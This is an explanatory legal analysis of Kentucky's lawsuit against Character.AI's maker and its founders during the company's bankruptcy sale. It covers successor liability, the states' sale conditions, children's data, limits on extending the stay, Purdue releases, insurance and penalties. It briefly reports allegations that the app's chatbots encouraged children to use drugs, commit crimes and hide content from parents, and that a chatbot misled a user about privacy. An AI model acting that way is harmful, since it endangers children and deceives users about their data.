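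No court is known to have issued Kentucky's injunction. Coleman asked for one that would bind the defendants' "successors", but it couldn't bind a buyer unless a court issued it. If Judge Shepherd had issued it before the sale, Kentucky could have relied on *Golden State Bottling v. NLRB* (1973), in which the US Supreme Court held that a company that bought a bottling business, knowing about its unfair labor practices, could be made to remedy them. Even then, Kentucky would have had to explain why the free and clear order didn't override that rule.

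If the sale closes first, Coleman can ask Judge Shepherd to add the buyer to the case. The buyer would argue that the bankruptcy court freed it from liability for anything Character Technologies did. That defense would probably succeed if Coleman relied only on evidence from before the sale.

Coleman would do better to sue over what the buyer itself does. In the General Motors bankruptcy, the federal appeals court in New York held in 2016 that a free and clear sale didn't protect the new company from claims based solely on its own later conduct. The KCPA also covers anyone "about to use" an unlawful practice, so Kentucky wouldn't have to wait for another child to get hurt. Bankruptcy judges often include a sentence in the sale order preserving governments' power to regulate the buyer after closing, and the states have good reason to insist on one here.

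A new suit would have an advantage over the old one, because the amended counting rules would apply to everything the new owner did in Kentucky. The buyer would also find it hard to claim ignorance. Character Technologies gave bidders information about its safety failures and possible legal trouble, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats* (2026).

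### Nine conditions from 40 attorneys general

Kentucky also tried to influence the sale by joining 38 other states and the District of Columbia in the notice of 14 October, which set nine conditions for anyone buying the app or its data. The coalition attached Coleman's complaint as its first exhibit. The notice describes chatbots that encouraged children to use illegal drugs, commit crimes and hide content from their parents, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's *Attorney General Ellison asks court to protect children and consumers* (2026).

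The table compares what Coleman asked for in Kentucky with four of the nine conditions that Rijo describes and one demand that the states added in November.

| What the states want from a sale | Closest request in Kentucky's lawsuit |
|---|---|
| Effective age checks | A general ban on unfair practices, with no mention of age checks |
| No characters posing as therapists, doctors or lawyers | A general ban on deceptive practices |
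| No training on chats beyond what users agreed to | An order against misuse of minors' data, but nothing for adults |
| Advertising opt-outs that apply to the whole account, not one device | None |
| No transfer of certain sensitive data or of models trained on it | None |

Coleman therefore agreed to more precise terms in October than he had requested from Judge Shepherd in January. He could still propose the same terms in Franklin County if the case gets that far. They would answer the objection that his injunction merely tells the defendants to obey the law.

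The conditions become binding only if the buyer agrees to them or Judge Shannon puts them in the sale order, whereas an injunction would be binding from the start. The states wrote that they were acting "out of an abundance of caution", to put everyone on notice.

On 5 November the company filed an initial template contract for buyers that contained none of the states' nine conditions (Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*). The version that Smirks and Pangs signed included statements by the company about user consent, age checks and minors, but these expire when the sale closes. The buyer made no privacy or safety commitments for the period afterward.

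### The states lose on the bidding rules

On 23 October, 31 states and the District of Columbia objected to the proposed rules for the auction, and others joined later. At a hearing on 30 October, Judge Shannon indicated that he would overrule the objections (Rijo, 2026, *Judge to overrule 40 states' objections to Character.ai's Disney sale rules*). He entered the order on 4 November.

The defeat was narrow because the order dealt only with how to run the auction, including its dates, the minimum bids and Disney's $700,000 fee if a rival outbid it. Judge Shannon hadn't yet decided whether the sale was lawful or what conditions to attach. The company also dropped a paragraph that would have treated a creditor's silence as consent to the sale. That could matter to an individual user or a small supplier who missed the deadline, since consent is one of the legal grounds for selling property free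 and clear of someone's interest in it.

The states did better on privacy. Federal bankruptcy law restricts the sale of personal information when a company has told customers it won't transfer that information. If the sale doesn't fit the company's privacy policy, a consumer privacy ombudsman, who is an independent adviser, must examine it. The judge must then consider the circumstances and find that nobody has shown that the sale would violate other laws, including state privacy statutes.

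Character Technologies argued that its policy already allowed the transfer. The Justice Department's bankruptcy office called the policy "ambiguous" and asked for an ombudsman on 27 October. It also quoted a chatbot telling a user that nothing would leave the conversation without permission. The policy is probably a better guide to the company's legal promises than a chatbot's unscripted reply. But a child who asked the app about privacy would have seen the reply and not the policy, and consumer protection law is meant to address that kind of gap.

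Judge Shannon encouraged the company to consider an ombudsman at the October hearing but didn't require one, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026), a news digest that cites MLex. He later ordered that one be appointed, according to Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*. The Justice Department named Lucy Thomson on 18 November. She had 13 days before the auction to examine the data from more than 21 million US accounts.

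### The November objection

The coalition had grown to 41 states and the District of Columbia, including Kentucky, by the time it objected to the Smirks and Pangs deal. The docket dates the objection 20 November, but the Illinois Attorney General dates it to the following Monday. The states argued that the buyer could resell the data, ignore deletion requests and use the chats however it liked. The sale included IP addresses and the risk scores Character.AI had assigned to users it flagged. Their broadest argument was that state law prevented the transfer of "the platform itself" without safeguards.

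They also wanted Judge Shannon to reject Smirks and Pangs as opening bidder and to deny it a $350,000 fee if another bidder won. The company had asked to keep the identity of the bidder's financial backer secret, calling it commercially sensitive. After the backer turned out to be Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm, the Justice Department's office and the ombudsman withdrew their objections to the choice of bidder, and the judge approved it. Smirks and Pangs won the auction, so the fee does not apply.

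The demand about AI models goes furthest beyond Kentucky's lawsuit. Deleting a child's chats doesn't remove what a model learned from them. *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026) cites two earlier FTC cases in support of the states' filing. The agency required WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, to destroy models built with data from children under 13, and imposed a similar requirement on the photo app Everalbum. Jones wants the sale paused until someone establishes what went into Character.AI's models.

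A pause would hurt creditors, because the company was losing money and an app that shuts down while lawyers study its training data may have no buyer left afterward. Adult users could also lose chats they want to keep. But the review might not have to start from nothing, because Character Technologies told its proposed buyer that it kept records of where the training data for each transferred model came from. Those records could also help Coleman prove that the company trained on children's conversations, so he too has a reason to make sure they are preserved through the sale.

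### What the company now says about children's accounts

The company made its biggest concession on 2 December, the day after the auction, when it announced that "no accounts of under-18 users, or their associated data" would go to Smirks and Pangs. It also denied that the deal was a sale to a data buyer, arguing that existing users need their accounts and chat histories to keep using the app. That argument is fair for adults, most of whom would presumably want to keep them.

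Excluding the 2.1 million accounts with a declared age under 18 would be a real gain for the states. The announcement is much less clear about three other groups of data. The first is data from children who claimed to be adults, because the records would list them as adults. The second is chats by users who were minors at the time but are adults now, such as someone who joined at 16 in early 2023. The states wanted protection for chats that users "created when they were minors". The third is anything the models learned from children, because the models transfer as well.

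The announcement also leaves open what happens to the children's data that stays behind. Deleting it quickly would protect their privacy, but Kentucky may need some of it as evidence, particularly to show how many children in the state received harmful replies. A sensible court order would preserve the data needed for the lawsuits in secure storage, then require deletion.

The bankruptcy of the DNA testing company 23andMe is a recent precedent for a compromise. Several states agreed not to oppose the company's sale once the buyer accepted safeguards, including a permanent right for customers to delete their genetic data, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute. The court approved the sale, which closed in July 2025. The buyer, a research institute controlled by 23andMe's founder, had an obvious interest in keeping customers' trust. Smirks and Pangs is a few weeks old and has no reputation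 to protect, so written terms matter more in its case.

As of 5 December, the sale was awaiting approval. Judge Shannon had scheduled the hearing for 7 and 8 December, and the company expected to close both deals around 31 December. If Smirks and Pangs fails to complete its purchase, a backup bidder, Immersive Holdings LLC, can buy the app. The company's statement about under-18 accounts covers only the sale to Smirks and Pangs.

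## Bankruptcy and the founders: who could still be made to pay

Since the company's bankruptcy, Shazeer and De Freitas no longer look like the less promising defendants. They did when Coleman sued, because they had left the company and lived in California, and the complaint quoted no statement by De Freitas himself. But the company's sales won't bring in enough cash to cover its debts, and Kentucky's penalties will probably rank behind nearly all of them. Nobody has reported that either founder is bankrupt, and Shazeer reportedly made hundreds of millions of dollars from the Google deal.

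The founders are also the defendants most likely to contest the lawsuit, because their own money is at risk. Even if the company defaulted, Coleman would have to prove his case against the founders, and they could dispute whether the company broke the law.

### Could the bankruptcy halt the case against them?

The automatic stay protects the company that filed for bankruptcy, but lawsuits against its officers and shareholders normally continue. Maizel's *Extending the Stay* traces the exceptions to a 1983 extension of the stay in the bankruptcy of Johns-Manville, an asbestos manufacturer, and to a 1986 decision about A.H. Robins, which made the Dalkon Shield contraceptive. In the Robins case, a federal appeals court allowed the stay to cover other defendants in "unusual circumstances".

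The appeals court that covers Delaware took the same approach in *McCartney v. Integra National Bank North* (1997), a dispute over a loan that a bankrupt man had guaranteed. There are two main grounds for an extension:

- The bankrupt company and the other defendant are so closely identified that a judgment against the defendant would really be a judgment against the company.
- The company needs the protection in order to reorganize.

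A 2024 ruling about the social media site Parler suggests that neither ground would help Shazeer and De Freitas much. John Matze, a former Parler executive, had sued the company and several of its owners and former executives in Nevada, claiming they forced him out and took his stake. After Parler's owner filed for bankruptcy, it asked for a temporary halt to Matze's case against the former officers. Judge Craig Goldblatt of the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the District of Delaware refused (*In re Parlement Technologies, Inc.*, 2024). The table applies the company's four arguments to the Kentucky case.

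| Argument for a halt | Why Goldblatt rejected it | How it would fare for Character.AI's founders |
|---|---|---|
| The company must reimburse its former officers | Such duties are standard, and the company was only selling its assets | Badly, since Character Technologies is also selling everything |
| Handing over evidence would cost too much | That cost isn't usually a good enough reason | A little better, because most of the staff have left for Disney |
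| The case would distract managers | Every officer sued had already left | Badly, since both founders left in 2024 |
| A judgment could later bind the company | No trial was likely within the 60 days requested | Badly, because Kentucky can already seek a judgment against the company itself |

Judge Shannon, who has the Character.AI case, doesn't have to follow a colleague's ruling, and Delaware judges sometimes protect founders. *Del. Court Extends Ch. 11 Stay To Jambys Execs* (Lever, 2024) reports that one judge extended the stay to the two co-founders of an online clothing brand because they had given personal guarantees. Someone who guarantees a company's debt can be sued for it. Kentucky, by contrast, accuses Shazeer and De Freitas of breaking the law themselves.

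Courts elsewhere have recently been strict about extending the stay. A federal judge in Texas threw out an order that had shielded affiliates and co-defendants of the nursing home operator Genesis Healthcare from injury lawsuits, according to Paul Weiss' *Restructuring & Debt Capital Solutions Group Bulletin* (2026). In Michigan, which is in the same federal circuit as Kentucky, a magistrate judge concluded that a bankruptcy court can't extend the stay without applying the full test for an injunction, Octus reports.

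Kentucky also has an argument that Matze lacked. Its suit against the company should fall within the police power exception, so the stay shouldn't stop it. Extending the stay to the founders would at most delay Kentucky in collecting money from them. To stop the lawsuit itself, someone would have to persuade Judge Shannon to issue a separate injunction against a state government. News coverage of the bankruptcy mentions no request for an extension or an injunction.

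### What *Purdue Pharma* rules out

A temporary halt would only delay Kentucky. A release would help the founders far more because it would end the claim permanently, but the US Supreme Court sharply limited such releases in *Harrington v. Purdue Pharma* (2024).

Purdue made the opioid painkiller OxyContin. Its owners, members of the Sackler family, hadn't filed for bankruptcy themselves, but they offered up to $6 billion toward Purdue's bankruptcy plan. In return, the plan would have ended opioid claims against them, including claims by people who hadn't consented. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that a Chapter 11 plan can't end claims against people who haven't filed for bankruptcy unless the claimants consent.

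The dispute was over a catch-all clause that lets a plan include "any other appropriate provision" consistent with bankruptcy law. JD Supra, a website that publishes law firms' articles, explains that the Court read the clause narrowly because the items listed before it concern the bankrupt company's own rights and debts. The majority therefore wouldn't apply it to people who had never put their own assets before a bankruptcy court. The dissenters answered that such releases had been the best way to get money to victims, because owners won't contribute billions if they can still be sued afterward.

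A bankruptcy plan for Character Technologies couldn't release Kentucky's claims against Shazeer and De Freitas without Kentucky's consent, even if a majority of the other creditors voted for it. The founders could still offer the states money to settle, but each state would decide for itself whether to accept.

*Purdue* left open what counts as consent to a release. Most courts had accepted voluntary releases before the decision and disagreed mainly about the form of consent, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's *Opt-In/Opt-Out Releases Post-Purdue* (2024). Companies often send creditors a ballot with a box to tick to refuse the release. In *In re Smallhold* (2024), Goldblatt held that creditors who voted without ticking the box had consented, but that those who never voted had not. Coleman's office would be wise to tick the box on any ballot it returns. It has already signed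 the states' October notice, which Bot Mutiny describes as a reservation of rights, but a general reservation is much weaker than an explicit refusal.

The founders could get broader protection by filing for bankruptcy themselves, which seems very unlikely for Shazeer. Even that might not remove a penalty. An individual's bankruptcy normally cancels old debts, but not fines and penalties owed to a government that don't compensate it for a financial loss. This makes a civil penalty one of the better debts to hold against a bankrupt person, although it is one of the worst to hold against a bankrupt company. Connecticut relied on this exception when it objected to another company's plan, arguing that its claims against people who weren't bankrupt would probably have survived if those people had filed for bankruptcy themselves.

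### Claims that belong to the company

*Purdue* protects Kentucky's own claims, but it doesn't stop Character Technologies from giving up, settling or selling the company's claims, including any it might have against its founders.

Kentucky says the founders misled and endangered its residents, whereas a claim by the company would be that they harmed the company itself, for example by putting their own interests first when they negotiated a deal. Any money from the company's claim would go into the bankruptcy and be paid to creditors in order of rank, so probably none of it would go toward Kentucky's penalties.

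*Drivetrain, LLC v. Rogas*, a case in the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the District of Delaware, is an example of this kind of claim. Adam Rogas ran a company that was supposed to prevent fraud but was largely fraudulent itself, and he raised tens of millions of dollars with false financial information. After the company went bankrupt, a trust took over its legal claims, and the trustee sued Rogas.

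In the filings reported so far, no one accuses Shazeer or De Freitas of wronging Character Technologies, over the 2024 Google deal or anything else. Bankruptcy law lets a company undo certain transfers made in the two years before it filed, such as those for which an insolvent company got too little in return. The Google deal was about two months too early for that period, which began on 12 October 2024. State laws generally allow four years, but a challenger would have to show that the company got too little from the deal and was insolvent at the time or became so as a result. Character Technologies kept operating for more than two years after the deal.

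The line between the two kinds of claim isn't always clear. In a dispute described by the Connecticut Attorney General, Carrier's bankrupt subsidiary KFI proposed a plan that would have released Carrier from claims over PFAS, a group of long-lasting chemicals. Five states and the District of Columbia objected that the plan defined KFI's own claims so broadly that they included nearly all of theirs.

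Coleman's alter ego theory is vulnerable in bankruptcy. In *In re Emoral* (2014), people who said a chemical had injured them sued the company that had bought the manufacturer's business, arguing that the buyer was a mere continuation of the seller. The federal appeals court that covers Delaware held that this claim belonged to the bankrupt seller because any of the seller's creditors could have made it. The seller's trustee had already released the buyer, so the plaintiffs lost. Any creditor of Character Technologies could likewise argue that the founders and the company were one and the same. If a court treated that claim as the company's property, the company could sell or release it without Kentucky's consent.

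Coleman could reply that he is enforcing the law rather than collecting a debt, and that the answer depends on whether state law lets a company use the theory against its own shareholders. His claim that each founder personally broke the KCPA doesn't have this weakness, because no ordinary creditor could bring it, and Character Technologies doesn't own it and so can't sell it.

### What the sale papers say about claims and releases

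Rijo (2026), in *Disney budgets $180m for Character.ai staff, $20m for the bankrupt company*, reports that the sale will give Disney the code behind the chatbot's training, safety and serving systems, along with nine patents. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, the company also lists "certain Company claims" but doesn't define them.

One innocent explanation is that Disney wants to protect its new staff. It has hired about 65 people from Character Technologies, and Rijo reports that the terms called for the chief executive to be one of them. A company that hires most of another's workforce has good reason to buy any claims against those workers, so that no later trustee can sue them. This is only a guess, and it wouldn't explain buying claims against founders who left in 2024.

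A sale contract can specify whether the buyer gets the company's claims against its leaders. When the clothing retailer Francesca's sold its business in Chapter 11, the contract excluded claims against its directors, managers and officers, according to Bondoro's *Francesca's Acquisition*. Creditors could therefore still benefit from any lawsuit against them. Character Technologies' creditors should want to know whether Disney's contract also excludes such claims.

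According to the *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice*, the company would ask Judge Shannon to approve the "releases" in its agreements with Disney as part of a single transaction. Nobody has reported that these cover Shazeer, De Freitas, other former officers, shareholders or Google. In a deal like this, the buyer and seller typically release each other from claims, and sometimes each other's officers and affiliates too. If the company did release its former officers, it would give up its own claims against them but not Kentucky's.

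*Purdue* was about a plan rather than a sale, so someone could argue that a sale order may go further than a plan can. That would be strange, since creditors have fewer protections in a sale than in a plan and don't get to vote. The "free and clear" language doesn't help the founders either, because it covers only the assets being sold.

Kentucky's lawyers should still read the definitions before the hearing on 7 and 8 December. The general deadline for objecting to the sale was 18 November. Objectors can still challenge changes to Disney's agreement at the hearing, but they may be too late to challenge terms that have been in it since October. The simplest protection would be a sentence in the sale order stating that the order doesn't affect any government's claims against anyone other than the company and its buyers.

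### The founders' legal bills

Companies often promise to indemnify their officers, meaning to reimburse them for the expense of being sued over their work. Character Technologies is a Delaware corporation, and Delaware law allows a company to indemnify an officer who acted in good faith and reasonably believed he was serving the company's interests. Indemnification can cover judgments and fines as well as legal fees.

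A company can also promise to pay legal bills as they arrive, which is called advancement (Glasscock, 2020, *Perryman v. Stimwave Technologies Incorporated*). Executives still rely on these promises after they leave. In the Delaware Court of Chancery's *Maju Kuruvilla v. Bolt Financial, Inc*, a former chief executive sought advancement under an indemnification agreement to defend himself against his old company.

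Nobody has reported what Character Technologies promised Shazeer and De Freitas, though founders of companies backed by venture capital usually have agreements that cover their legal costs. If they do, the bankruptcy has reduced the company's promise of full payment to an unsecured claim. If $40 million is available for $50 million of ordinary debts, as in the earlier estimate, a founder who added a $1 million legal bill would get back about $780,000, after a wait.

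A founder would do worse seeking reimbursement for a judgment. Bankruptcy law disallows a reimbursement claim if the claimant and the company are both liable for the same debt and the claim is still contingent, meaning it depends on something that hasn't happened yet. So a founder couldn't reserve a share of the company's money now for a penalty he might owe Kentucky in 2028. The rule also protects suppliers and other creditors, who would otherwise help pay for the founders' alleged violations.

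### Insurance

A standard directors' and officers' insurance policy repays the company when the company covers an officer's costs, and pays the officer directly when the company can't. The founders may therefore have a way to pay their lawyers that doesn't depend on the bankruptcy.

The insurance can run out, though, because legal fees usually count against the policy's limit. Strine, then a Delaware judge, described a case in which former directors had used nearly all of their insurance to fight fraud allegations and turned to the company for the rest of their legal fees. If Shazeer and De Freitas did the same, the company would have no money to spare.

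The family lawsuits may already have used up some of the coverage. Insurers often treat related claims as a single claim, dated to the first. If they linked Kentucky's case to Megan Garcia's, both would draw on the policy in force in October 2024. Nobody has reported the size of the policy or how much of it is left.

Insurance is much less likely to pay the penalties. Policies commonly exclude fines and penalties, and insurers usually refuse to cover disgorgement because it takes away money the person had no right to keep. Many policies also exclude deliberate fraud, but only after a final ruling that it occurred, so an insurer might pay for years of defense and then refuse to pay the judgment.

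Inexcusable carelessness is enough for a finding of willfulness under the KCPA, so such a finding wouldn't necessarily trigger the fraud exclusion. It might not trigger California's separate ban on insuring losses caused by a policyholder's "wilful act" either. An exclusion for penalties would apply regardless, so insurance would help the founders contest the case but probably wouldn't pay Kentucky if they lost.

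### What each founder could owe from his own pocket

The founders would have to pay most of any judgment with their own money. The size of the judgment depends on whether a court holds each man liable only for his own conduct or for the company's as well.

| Basis for liability | What a founder could owe | Effect of the company's bankruptcy |
|---|---|---|
| His own willful violations | Up to $6,000 for Shazeer (his own remark and two statements on the company's website) and $4,000 for De Freitas (the two website statements), if a court holds each man responsible for them, plus any other acts Coleman proves | None |
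| Company practices he controlled | Penalties for more of the company's acts before August 2024, if he was willful and the court accepts control as enough | None |
| Disgorgement | His own gains, as far as Coleman can trace them to Kentucky users | Little, unless the company also claims the money |
| Alter ego | Everything the company owes Kentucky | The company might own the claim |

Only the alter ego theory would make the founders liable for everything, including what the company did after they left. Under joint liability, Kentucky could collect the whole amount from any one defendant, but only once. The maximum penalty for one violation per declared minor's account is $54.6 million. If Kentucky won that amount and its penalties ranked equally with other claims, it would receive about $20.9 million from the bankruptcy and could pursue the founders for the remaining $33.7 million. If its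 penalties ranked last, it could pursue them for the full $54.6 million.

Disgorgement would normally be limited to what each founder gained. In *Liu v. SEC* (2020), the US Supreme Court said that courts have traditionally made wrongdoers give up their own profits, with an exception for partners in wrongdoing. The decision concerns a federal securities statute, but a Kentucky judge could apply the same principle. Coleman would then have to show what Shazeer and De Freitas each received, rather than seek the company's total subscription revenue from them.

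Shazeer's reasons to fight would be the disgorgement request, the risk of a larger count of violations and the damage to his reputation. It is unknown whether De Freitas could pay a large judgment.

Kentucky might also have trouble collecting its penalties in California, where the founders could again invoke the old rule that a state need not enforce another state's penal laws. They would have a harder time using that rule against disgorgement that returns money to subscribers.
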